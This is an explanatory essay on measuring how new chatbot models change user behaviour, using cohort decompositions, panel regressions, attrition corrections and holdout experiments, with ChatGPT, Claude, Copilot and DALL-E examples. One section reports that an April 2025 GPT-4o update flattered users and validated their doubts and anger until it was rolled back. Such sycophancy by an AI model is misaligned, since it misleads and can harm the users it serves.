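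Analysts who group users by age, country and sign-up date at once soon have very few users in some groups. Economists often use a regression method called Oaxaca–Blinder to account for many characteristics. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that this method and Kitagawa's give the same results only in special circumstances, so analysts shouldn't compare composition effects across the two.

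An average can give equal weight to each message, conversation or user. Suppose two users each send 10 messages a day, with 8 of the first user's messages about work but only 2 of the second's. If the second user starts sending 30 a day with the same mix of subjects, the work share of messages falls from 50% to 35%, but the average of the two users' work shares stays at 50%. Weighting by messages better describes the data a developer might train on, while weighting by users better shows whether the typical person's habits have changed.

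OpenAI's two series sample messages differently. The 2025 paper took one message from each sampled conversation. For the first version of Signals, Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages uniformly, which gave long conversations more influence, and they warned that some shares would differ as a result. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) found that between July 2024 and June 2025, the information-seeking share rose from 14% to 24% in the paper but only from 16.7% to 18.3% in version 3.0 of Signals. If people look things up in short conversations, the sampling could explain why the paper's 2025 figure is higher, but not why its 2024 figure is lower, so something else probably contributed. Mixing the series would also make work use appear to recover, from 27% in the paper for June 2025 to 32.2% in Signals for September 2026.

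### Continuing users and entrants

Kitagawa's formula requires a rate for every group in both periods. A cohort that signed up after the first period has a weight of zero and no rate in that period. If the analyst uses the cohort's second-period rate for the first period too, the cohort's whole contribution counts as a change in composition. Any other number would assign the cohort a change in behaviour that nobody observed.

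The analyst can avoid inventing a rate by comparing newcomers with continuing users, those active in both periods. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the continuing users' work share in the two periods. Entrants send a fraction $n$ of the messages in the second period, with a work share of $N_1$. Leavers sent a fraction $x$ of the messages in the first, with a work share of $X_0$. Then

$$S_0 = C_0 + x(X_0 - C_0), \qquad S_1 = C_1 + n(N_1 - C_1)$$

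and subtracting one from the other gives

$$S_1 - S_0 = (C_1 - C_0) + n(N_1 - C_1) - x(X_0 - C_0)$$

The first term is the change among continuing users, the second is the effect of entrants, and the third is the effect of departures.

Suppose that some of the later users in the earlier example left after sending 10% of all messages in the first period, with a work share of 30%. Everyone else continued, and their work share fell from 50% to 30%. Entrants sent half of the messages in the second period, with a work share of 24%. The continuing users account for −20 points, and entrants account for 0.5 × (24 − 30) = −3 points. Departures add 2 points, because those who left used the chatbot less for work than those who stayed. The total is again −21 points.

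The cohort version attributed 18 points to behaviour because it treated all later users as one group. People who then left had lowered the group's starting average, so its work share appeared to fall by 15 points, although it fell by 20 among those who stayed.

Even the 20-point change has two possible sources. Each continuing user may ask less about work, or those who always asked mostly about personal matters may send more messages. To separate these, the analyst can apply Kitagawa's formula again, treating each continuing user as a separate group. This requires several messages from the same person in both periods. Almost nobody appears twice in the ChatGPT paper's main sample, which has 1.1 million messages from a service with hundreds of millions of users. The smaller sample that Chatterji and colleagues used to compare occupations has 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users,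 or roughly 12 per person. That would be too few to describe any one user but could be enough to estimate an average across all of them.

### The growth of non-work use in ChatGPT

According to Chatterji and colleagues, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in late June 2024 to 73% a year later. Non-work messages rose from 238 million to 1,911 million a day, and work messages from 213 million to 716 million. Work messages therefore more than tripled, even though their share fell by 20 points.

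Newcomers alone could have produced this rise. If they sent 60% of the messages in June 2025, and 86% of those were non-work, the overall non-work share would have reached 73% even if earlier users had stayed at 53%. Checking whether this happened requires looking at the earlier users separately.

The paper separates the two with a chart of cumulative cohorts. The first line shows the non-work share among everyone who first used ChatGPT in or before the second quarter of 2024. The next line adds those who joined in the third quarter, and so on. Another line shows all users. In June 2024 the first line and the line for all users start at essentially the same point, because nearly everyone using ChatGPT had joined by then. The first line then rose, tracking the line for all users very closely. It would have stayed near 53% if newcomers had caused the whole rise.

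The gap between these two lines in June 2025 is the entrants' effect, $n(N_1 - C_1)$, with the earliest cohort standing in for the continuing users. If the gap were 2 points, for example, newcomers would account for 2 of the 20 points and changes within the earliest cohort for the other 18. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the work share fell mainly because use changed within cohorts. A coauthor has since attributed more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use to changes within cohorts. If that growth is measured as a share of messages, these changes account for more than 13 of the 20 points. Without the underlying calculation, outsiders can't tell how much the estimate depends on the base period or weights.

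The other lines are easy to misread. In the paper's chart of message volumes, which also uses cumulative cohorts, subtracting one line from the next gives the number of messages from the users who joined in between. This does not work for shares. Write $L_{k-1}$ for the non-work share on one line, $L_k$ for the next, and $v$ for the new cohort's share of the messages behind the second line. The new cohort's own non-work share is

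$$r_k = L_{k-1} + \frac{L_k - L_{k-1}}{v}$$

If the line for earlier users is at 70%, the line that adds a new cohort is at 72%, and that cohort sends a fifth of the messages behind the second line, then the cohort's own share is 70 + 2/0.2 = 80%. The new cohort differs from the earlier users by 10 points, although the lines are only 2 points apart, so lines that are close together can hide a real difference between cohorts. Chatterji and colleagues report that successive cohorts had a higher share of non-work messages.

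There is good evidence that newcomers explain only a minor part of the rise in the year to June 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use continued to follow past trends, while users over 35 sent a larger share of messages than before. But it doesn't divide users by sign-up date, so it doesn't rule out that newcomers matter more now than they did in 2025.

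### Why a change within a cohort need not come from the model

Everyone in the earliest cohort received newer models during the year, but much else changed too. The cohort is also broad, including both people who tried ChatGPT in its first week in 2022 and people who joined in June 2024. If those who joined in 2024 became more active, or if people who wrote an occasional cover letter left, the cohort's non-work share could rise without any individual changing what they asked about. The same would happen if people who mostly chatted about their own lives sent more messages and office workers did not.

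Some users may have moved their work elsewhere. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), people who used ChatGPT for work on their own accounts often persuaded their companies to buy enterprise accounts, which OpenAI's figures exclude. A cohort's non-work share would rise if it lost those work messages, or if programmers took their questions to coding tools instead. Early users are probably more likely than newcomers to have made either move, so migration could explain part of the rise in their non-work share that looks like a change in habits.

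Learning could be another cause. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. The second number exaggerates the change because it counts every kind of task a user has ever tried, so it can't fall. The data cover accounts created from mid-October 2025 and activity through May 2026, so only accounts created in about the first six weeks could reach the six-month mark. These users reached it in April or May, around the time OpenAI released a new image generator, so some of the apparent learning may be a response to the new feature.

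New features affect long-standing users as well as newcomers. In the paper's data, requests involving images and other media grew from 2% of messages in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later, with a spike after OpenAI released new image-generation capabilities in spring 2025. Even if none of these requests concerned work, and the work share of all other messages had stayed the same, this growth would explain only about 2.4 of the 20 points. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes another rise, to 7.8% of messages in the Signals data, after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. An analyst has to decide whether such a release counts as a change of model or of product, because that determines whether the extra requests are part of the model-to-data effect.

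The season probably explains little of the rise from one June to the next, because school holidays and office routines follow about the same calendar each year. It could matter more when comparing July 2024 with September 2026. Comparing September with September would reduce that problem.

Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per active user had grown in every cohort. They attributed this both to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do. The first is a model-to-data effect, while the second may be organic. Either could raise use in all cohorts at once, so the cohort charts can't show how much each contributed.

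A new model can also cause a composition effect. In the worked example, the 3 points from composition might have arisen only because a new model explained homework better and attracted students. The 18 points from behaviour might have occurred under the old model too, as people found more uses for the chatbot at home. The new model would then have caused only the 3 points, and an analyst who equated behaviour with the model's influence would have wrongly attributed the 18 points to it.

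## Following the same users over time

The average for a sign-up cohort can change even if none of its members change, for instance because light users leave. Panel analysis deals with this by comparing each user with their own past.

### A constant for each user and each month

Write $y_{it}$ for the outcome of user $i$ in month $t$, such as the share of their queries that ask for personal advice. Let $x_{it}$ be 1 if they use the new model that month and 0 if they use the old one. The standard regression is

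$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta x_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever the rest does not explain. The user constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything about a person that stays the same throughout, such as their sign-up date and, usually, their profession. The month constant $\gamma_t$ absorbs everything that affects all users equally in that month, such as a public holiday.

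Suppose personal advice rises from 10% to 16% of queries among users who switch to a new model in April, and from 2% to 5% among users who keep the old one. The user constants remove the 8-point gap that existed before the switch, and the month constants remove the 3-point rise common to both groups, which leaves a $\beta$ of 3 points. But if people going through a divorce tend to pay for the newest model and also ask more about their marriage, $\beta$ includes the effect of the divorce, which neither set of constants removes.

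If everyone gets the new model on the same day, $\beta$ can't be estimated, because the month constants absorb the model's effect along with everything else that happened from April on. The panel can still show that the same people changed, which rules out newcomers as the explanation, but it can't show that the model caused the change.

### Sign-up date, tenure and calendar time

An analyst cannot measure how much users learn by replacing $x_{it}$ with tenure, because tenure is the current date minus the sign-up date, and the constants already account for both.

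Let $a$ be the change in the outcome for each month of tenure, $p$ the change for each calendar month, and $c$ the difference between one month's sign-ups and the next month's. For any number $s$,

$$a \cdot \text{tenure} + p \cdot \text{date} + c \cdot \text{sign-up} = (a+s) \cdot \text{tenure} + (p-s) \cdot \text{date} + (c+s) \cdot \text{sign-up}$$

because the added terms sum to $s(\text{tenure} - \text{date} + \text{sign-up})$, which is zero. Demographers have the same problem with age, calendar period and year of birth. As *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) explains, infinitely many combinations of the three slopes fit the data equally well.

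Here is an example with invented shares of queries that ask for personal advice:

| Signed up in | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| April | – | 5% | 6% |
| July | – | – | 6% |

Two different explanations fit this table exactly. In the first, the company keeps making its model warmer, which raises every user's share of advice requests by one percentage point a quarter, regardless of how long they have used the chatbot. In the second, the model has no effect. Users' shares rise by a point a quarter as they learn what the chatbot is good for, and each new cohort starts one point higher than the previous cohort did. If the trends continue, everyone's share will be 7% in October under either explanation, so waiting for more data won't help tell them apart.

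The data do determine two sums. Following the same people gives $a + p$, and comparing successive cohorts at the same tenure gives $p + c$. In the table, each sum is one point per quarter. Splitting the sums requires a further assumption, and the split will be wrong if that assumption is wrong. The analyst might assume that people stop learning after a year, so that any steady trend among older accounts is due to calendar time. They might instead assume that successive cohorts are alike.

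The problem affects only straight-line trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) notes that analysts can estimate bends and jumps without such an assumption. For example, they can tell from the data that users change by 2 points more in their first quarter than in their second, but not whether the two changes were 3 points and 1 point or 2 points and 0.

Even this can fail if the panel adds new users less often than it observes them, a case covered in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026). Suppose the panel contains only people who joined in January, April, July or October. Every April, each person's tenure is a multiple of three months. A pattern that repeats every three months could then come from the calendar, such as quarterly reports at work, or from tenure.

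*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that it is a conceptual error to assume that age, period and cohort have independent, additive effects. The objection applies to chatbots too, because a new model may change the habits of someone in their first week far more than those of someone who has used the product for two years. People who joined just before the release would then look like an unusual cohort, although they differ from others only in how new they were at the time.

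### A panel of Copilot users

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The data did not show when anyone signed up, so the researchers kept only people with no conversations from January to March and treated them as new. They sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, to get enough heavy users. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

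Individual users changed little over time. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, judging by sentence length, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%. Changes across the whole user population were about three times as large. For example, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. People who joined later also behaved differently from those who joined earlier. The researchers conclude that newcomers drove the population trends, whereas OpenAI's study found that newcomers explained only a minor part of the fall in the share of ChatGPT use that was for work.

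In the notation above, $a + p$ was small and $p + c$ was large. The researchers' conclusion follows if calendar time had little effect. It seems less likely that calendar time and experience had opposite effects of about the same size.

The end date is a bigger problem. The comparison of early and late joiners covers people active on one to four days. Someone who joined in late September had little time to be active on more days, so the late group probably includes more people who later became heavy users. Heavy users wrote more complex messages even early on, so the data's end date may explain part of the difference between the groups.

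### Users who leave

Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half are light users who send 2 messages a day, and half are heavy users who send 10, so the average is 6. Six months later, 50 light users and 350 heavy users remain. Their average is 9, which is 50% higher, even though each of them sends as many messages as before.

Comparing each remaining user with their own past correctly shows no change here, but it would be misleading if people left because their use was declining. The remaining users would then be those who had found more to do with the chatbot, and their growth would overstate how a typical newcomer's use changes over time.

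One correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each remaining user more heavily the less likely such a user was to stay. If $R_i$ is 1 for users who stayed and 0 for the others, and $\pi_i$ is the estimated probability that user $i$ would stay, the corrected average is

$$\frac{\sum_i R_i\, y_i / \pi_i}{\sum_i R_i / \pi_i}$$

In the example, light users had a 10% chance of staying, so each of the 50 who remain counts as 10 people. Heavy users had a 70% chance, so each counts as about 1.43. The weighted average is 6 again.

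Weighting the users who stayed to represent those who left assumes that every kind of user had some chance of staying, and that among people with the same recorded history, those who left would have behaved like those who stayed. If 50 of 500 light users remain, each also represents nine who left. If those 50 stayed because they had found a use that the other 450 never did, the weights multiply the error.

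Worst-case bounds avoid that assumption and require only that the outcome has known limits. Suppose 20% of new users ask for personal advice in their first month. Six months later, 60% of the users remain, and 30% of those ask for it. If everyone had stayed, the share asking could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the users who left had asked, to 58%, if all of them had, so the analyst can't tell whether it rose. If only 5% of users had left, the range would be 28.5% to 33.5%, and the rise would be clear. An outcome with no natural maximum, such as messages per day, has no upper bound unless the analyst chooses a cap.

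Both methods estimate what would have happened if nobody had left. That is the wrong estimate for predicting how much training text the users will supply, because people who have left supply none. It is also misleading if a new model drove them away, since their departure is then one of the model's effects.

### OpenAI's figures for depth and breadth

In OpenAI's June 2026 figures, users six months after sign-up sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The figures come from a 0.1% sample of users. For messages, OpenAI compared each user's latest 28 days with their first 28 days after creating the account. It excluded banned users, users under 18, and people who sent nothing in those first 28 days.

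OpenAI does not say whether it counts people who later left as sending zero messages. If 1,000 users start at 10 messages a day, 400 leave and the rest rise to 15, average use has grown by 50% among those who stayed but fallen by 10% across everyone who started. With leavers counted as zeros, the 600 who stayed would have to reach 25 messages a day for the average to rise by 50%.

Measured growth also depends on whether OpenAI averaged users' individual growth rates or compared total messages. If one user goes from 10 messages to 30 and another from 30 to 10, the total is unchanged. But the ratio of later to earlier messages is 3 for the first user and one third for the second, so the average ratio is 1.67, which looks like growth of 67%.

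The count of tasks is cumulative, so someone who starts with four kinds of task and swaps one for a new kind each month will have tried eight after four months, while still using only four at a time. Classifier errors also accumulate. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories, and if the classifier mislabels one recipe request as translation, it permanently adds a kind of task to the user's total.

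*Adopt ≠ Adapt* instead counted the distinct kinds of task in each quarter of a user's active days, and found that the number fell by 10–30% from the first quarter to the last. The two studies cover different products and use different categories, but their results are compatible, because people can keep trying new kinds of task while doing fewer kinds in any one period.

### Why experienced Claude users do better

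Anthropic's March 2026 report compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrowly defined task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. With further controls for the model, the kind of use and the country, it was about 4 points. The report's summary gives the difference as 10%, presumably the same gap in relative terms.

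Personal conversations made up 38% of the total for people who had joined a year earlier and 44% for the newest users. Experienced users were also 8.7 percentage points less likely to simply give Claude an instruction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

All of this comes from one week in February, so it compares different people instead of following the same people over time. Within a single week, tenure also determines sign-up date, since everyone with a year's tenure joined in February 2025. So no control variable can separate the effect of experience from a difference between early and late adopters.

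Anthropic suggests that users may have learned to get more out of Claude. The controls make it less likely that experienced users get better results simply because they bring easier tasks. But one task cluster covers corporate financial analysis, valuation and modelling, so it could include both a banker and a first-year student. The banker might get better results even on their first day with Claude.

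The gap could instead be a cohort difference. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical. Its June edition (Anthropic, 2026) used tenure as a proxy for enthusiasm about AI because tenure distinguishes early adopters from later ones.

Survival is the remaining explanation, because the sample can't include people who had stopped using Claude. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 55%, for an average of 65%. If the more successful half are three times as likely to still be using Claude six months later, the average among those who remain is 70%. That is five points higher than the average for all new users, even if nobody has learned anything. For a gap of three points, the more successful half would need to be only about twice as likely to stay.

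The success measure may add to the gap. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used a language model to label whether users had completed their tasks, and a manual check showed that the label mostly reflected whether the user had a concrete task at all. The model often labelled a conversation that was just "Hi" as incomplete. If Claude's judgements have the same tendency, experienced users could score higher just because they make less small talk, although comparing users within the same task should remove some of this effect.

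The Copilot panel is better evidence about learning because it followed the same people. Their completion rate barely rose, while heavy users completed more tasks from early on. This suggests that cohort differences and survival, more than learning, explain Anthropic's gap. The evidence isn't decisive because about half or more of Copilot conversations were simple lookups, which leave users little to learn.

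To test for survival, Anthropic could take everyone who joined in August and compare the first-month success of users still active in February with that of users who had left. If the users who stayed were already more successful in their first month, survival explains part of the gap. Any later improvement among them would combine learning with the effect of newer models.

### Growth in messages per ChatGPT user

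Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per user grew in every ChatGPT sign-up cohort, and that earlier cohorts consistently sent more than later ones. Because the average covers only people active in a given week, departures by light users could have produced some of the growth.

The total number of messages from the earliest cohort is better evidence. It declined somewhat during 2023, started growing again in late 2024, and by 2025 was higher than ever. Nobody can join a cohort after it closes, and people who leave count as zeros in its total. The people who stayed or came back must therefore have increased their use by more than was lost when others left.

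Chatterji and colleagues gave two reasons for the growth: better models and users gradually discovering new uses. Its timing is a clue to how much each contributed. If users were steadily discovering new uses, the earliest cohort's use should have risen from the beginning, unless departing users offset the increase in 2023. If use started growing faster in the same month of 2024 for cohorts that joined a year apart, time since joining could not explain it, because that time would have differed between them. A better model could, but so could a new feature or the spread of chatbots through workplaces.

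The two reasons also overlap, since a better model gives its users more to discover. To measure how much of the growth would have happened without the better model, OpenAI would have had to keep some of these users on the old one during the same months.

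## Keeping a random group of users on an older model

A company can estimate what its users would have done without a new model by keeping a random group of them, called a holdout cohort, on the old one. Everyone else moves to the new model, and both groups experience the same holidays, news and competitors' product launches.

### Setting up the holdout

The company randomly assigns users to the two groups before the release. It should assign whole accounts rather than individual conversations, which are too short for habits to form. Browser cookies are a poor substitute for accounts, since someone with a phone and a laptop has two cookies and could end up in both groups. The company also has to assign each new account when it opens, or the group on the older model will contain no new users.

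While everyone still uses the old model, the analyst can run an A/A test, which compares two groups that receive identical treatment. If the groups' queries differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the assignment or the logging.

On release day, the company freezes the old model for the holdout, along with its tools and its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The system prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt of a flattering version of GPT-4o to reduce much of the harm quickly, before restoring the earlier model. Features outside the model, such as a new image generator, should reach both groups on the same day so that the comparison doesn't include their effect.

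The company then logs the same data for both groups for several months, with the same sampling rate, usage classifier and rating buttons.

The analyst compares the groups as the company originally assigned them. Some holdout users will open a second account to get the new model, and others will quit. Moving these people to the other group or dropping them from the analysis would undo the randomisation, because they probably differ from the users who did neither. Someone who quit in June is still counted in the holdout in September, as a user who made no requests.

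### What the difference measures

In a hypothetical example, 28% of users asked for personal advice in March, before the release. In September, 30% of the holdout asked for it, compared with 36% of users on the new model. The 6-point difference between the groups estimates the model-to-data effect, and the holdout's 2-point rise estimates organic change.

If the company updates the new model in June and again in August, the difference between the groups in September combines the effects of the release and both updates. The analyst can't tell which mattered, but can detect several small changes that add up to a large one. Facebook keeps a holdout group for a similar purpose. According to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, such groups measure the long-term cumulative effect of many experiments.

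Comparing the two groups misses the release's effect on who signs up. Random assignment puts some of the new users the release attracts in the group kept on the older model, where their requests look like organic change. The comparison is also complicated if the company trains later models on data from both groups.

### Separating immediate effects from learning

The 6 points could have two sources. The new model may prompt personal questions straight away. Users may also learn over several months that it is good at such conversations, and start bringing it problems they would once have kept to themselves. They may continue to do this after the company replaces the model again, so the second effect could last longer in the data.

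To separate the two, the company can switch both groups to one model at the end and check whether their queries still differ. If it also splits each group at random, so that half get the old model and half get the new one, it can fill in the whole of this table:

| Model used for the past six months | Share asking for advice when served the old model | When served the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 33% |
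| New | 31% | 36% |

Write $Y(m,h)$ for the share when users get model $m$ now and have a history with model $h$. The total difference is

$$Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old}) = \underbrace{[Y(\text{new},\text{old}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old})]}_{\text{immediate effect}} + \underbrace{[Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{new},\text{old})]}_{\text{learned effect}}$$

In the example, the immediate and learned effects are both 3 points. But if the company had switched everyone to the old model, it would have found a learned effect of only 1 point. Users who have learned to confide in a warm model may stop when a colder one answers them.

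The analyst has to measure the learned effect soon after the switch, because the holdout users start learning about the new model too. The first message of each conversation is the best evidence, since later messages also depend on the model's replies.

Chatbots that remember earlier conversations complicate this test. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) points out that an effect can change over time because users learn or because the system adapts to them. After the switch, a chatbot may still have six months of notes about a user's marriage and mention the marriage unprompted. To measure only what users have learned, the company would have to turn off these memories for both groups during the final comparison.

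### Google's experiments on advertising

In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe how Google used this kind of switch to study ads on its search pages. They wanted to know whether people learn to ignore ads in general after seeing poor ones, and to look at ads after seeing good ones.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), the researchers' own summary, explains that simply running a long test did not work because the immediate effect of a change in the ads varied with the season and with other system updates. These variations could be larger than the learned effect, and the team found them basically impossible to model. They therefore showed both groups the same ads at the end of the test and attributed any remaining difference in clicking to what people had seen before.

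This gave no results until the test ended, typically after about three months. To follow learning as it happened, the team added a second experiment. Each day they drew a fresh random sample from a large pool of cookies that normally received the standard ads, and gave that sample the experimental ads for one day. The sample and the long-term group saw the same ads on the same day, but only the long-term group had months of experience with them.

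Across ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and roughly followed an exponential curve. If $L_\infty$ is the eventual learned effect and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning, the effect after time $t$ is

$$L(t) = L_\infty\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

If $\tau$ were 60 days for a chatbot (an invented value), a two-week test would show 21% of the eventual learned effect, a three-month test 78%, and a six-month test 95%. Chatbot users may not follow such a curve at all, since they can keep finding new uses for years.

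Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, the cut was good for both users and the business, although in short tests more ads might have seemed to bring in more money.

Some people asked whether the results might reflect only the unusual users who keep the same cookie for months. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this unlikely, because ad quality predicted how users' behaviour changed, and there is no obvious reason for it to predict a bias in cookies. A chatbot provider can largely avoid the problem by assigning accounts to groups instead of cookies. But the daily experiment would be harder to run on a chatbot, since users may notice when the model changes for a day, and a conversation may continue after the model has changed back.

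Effects can also shrink with time. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a Microsoft study of online experiments, covers both novelty effects, which fade as users lose interest in something new, and primacy effects, which grow as users get used to it. According to the study, if the difference between groups has levelled off before the test ends, the last measurement can stand for the long-term effect.

### How many users it takes

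Suppose 30% of users ask for personal advice in a given month, and the company wants to detect a difference of half a percentage point. The holdout is small and everyone else is in the comparison group, so nearly all the sampling error comes from the holdout. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the holdout needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.005^2} \approx 66{,}000 \text{ users}$$

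The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the two groups were equally large, each would need about 132,000 users. The required size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 1-point difference takes about 16,000 users in the holdout, while detecting a 0.1-point difference takes about 1.6 million.

These numbers are small for a large provider. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry* (2025). A group of 66,000 is less than 0.01% of that. Looking for the same half-point difference separately in each of eight sign-up cohorts would take about 530,000 users in total.

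Dropout increases the number of users the holdout needs. Suppose 30% of each group leaves before September, and the rest behave as expected. Leavers count as not asking for advice, so the share who ask falls from 30% to 21%, and the difference between the groups falls from 0.5 to 0.35 percentage points. The holdout then needs about 106,000 users at the start. An analyst who compares only the people still active needs about 94,000, but randomisation no longer makes the groups comparable if the two models drove away different kinds of people.

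Unequal dropout is worse because a larger sample doesn't fix it. If 32% of the holdout leave but only 30% of the other group, and the model has no effect on what the remaining users ask, the shares are 20.4% in the holdout and 21.0% in the other group. This 0.6-point gap is larger than the effect the company was looking for. The model caused it by changing how many people use the chatbot, not what they ask. The analyst should report departures separately and use weighting or worst-case bounds to estimate what the users who left would have asked.

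Holdout users who get the new model through a second account also reduce the measured difference. If 10% of them do this and behave like everyone else on the new model, the half-point difference shrinks to 0.45 points and the holdout needs about 81,000 users.

### Running the same prompts on two models

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence, from an experiment on image generation, that a better model changes what people type. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without their knowledge. Participants did not know which model they had.

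People with the unmodified DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people with DALL-E 2 did, and the gap widened as they wrote more prompts. They were also more likely to reuse and refine their earlier prompts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups, so the extra words were not just filler. Because the models were assigned at random, the difference in prompts is an effect of the model, though it developed within a single session of at most 25 minutes.

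To find out how much the new prompts mattered, the researchers ran the prompts from each of these two groups on both models. They scored each image by its similarity to the target, using embeddings. This table gives the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

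The total gain was 0.0164, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Running the old prompts on the new model gave 0.0084 of this, about 51%. Jahani and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.0079, about 48%, to people adapting their prompts. The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

The even split depends on the order of the comparison, as in a Kitagawa decomposition. If the prompts change first and the model second, the new prompts account for only 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, which is not statistically different from zero. The longer prompts helped mainly because DALL-E 3 could act on the extra detail. The estimate of 0.0079 is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain.

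Having GPT-4 automatically rewrite prompts did not replace this adaptation. The rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, often because it added details or changed what the person had asked for.

Jahani and colleagues studied only one model change and left text generation to later research. A chatbot provider could use the same method on a holdout by running each group's opening messages on both models. The method would not work for whole conversations, because a follow-up such as "make the second one shorter" makes no sense after a different reply. It also measures how well each model answers the changed queries, which is less useful for explaining why people began asking about their marriages. The study's first result, that random assignment to a better model changed what people wrote, is more relevant to that question.

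### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Short tests can miss problems like the sycophancy in one of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o. OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

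OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. The company changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

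A longer test with the same measurements might not have helped. If users enjoy flattery, their ratings could stay high for months. According to the New York Times, as relayed in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but OpenAI overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. A six-month holdout that measured only return visits could have made the update look even better. OpenAI noticed the problem within days of the release, so the test mainly lacked a measure of sycophancy.

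A longer holdout could have caught effects that build up. For example, users might gradually ask for more reassurance, or stop asking for criticism of their plans. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. OpenAI also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was common. A longer test gives memories more time to accumulate.

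A holdout could also have detected a slow drift across versions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If each had raised the share of users who ask for personal advice by 0.3 points, a test designed to detect a half-point change would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting each increase. Comparing other users with a group kept on the original GPT-4o would have shown the full 1.5-point difference. It would also have helped explain why OpenAI was seeing more requests for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. OpenAI said that AI and society had "co-evolved", but not how much of the rise its own models had caused.

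### Users who notice and leave

Holdout users may read about a new model, discover they don't have it, and switch to a competitor. People can care a lot about which model they use. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT, told an interviewer he had been struck by how strongly people felt about a model's personality (reported by Dataconomy). OpenAI later brought the model back.

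Facebook's holdout suggests that a company can keep such a group together for years. Since 2013 Facebook has shown no ads to a random 0.5% of its users, without telling them. In 2022 Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 users from inside and outside this group, and concluded that unequal dropout was not a concern because the two groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time. But few people would leave Facebook because it showed them no ads, whereas chatbot users kept on an older model are missing a newer one they may want. Even so, people who saw ads on Facebook spent 9.4% less time on it than people who didn't.

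It is easier to keep users from noticing which model they have during a small update than during a major launch. In May 2026 OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), so a holdout user would have seen the same label as everyone else. If a company announces a model with a new name, it can expect some holdout users to notice. It should then compare how many users leave each group every week and be prepared to end the test early, while the groups are still comparable.

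### Cost, safety and consent

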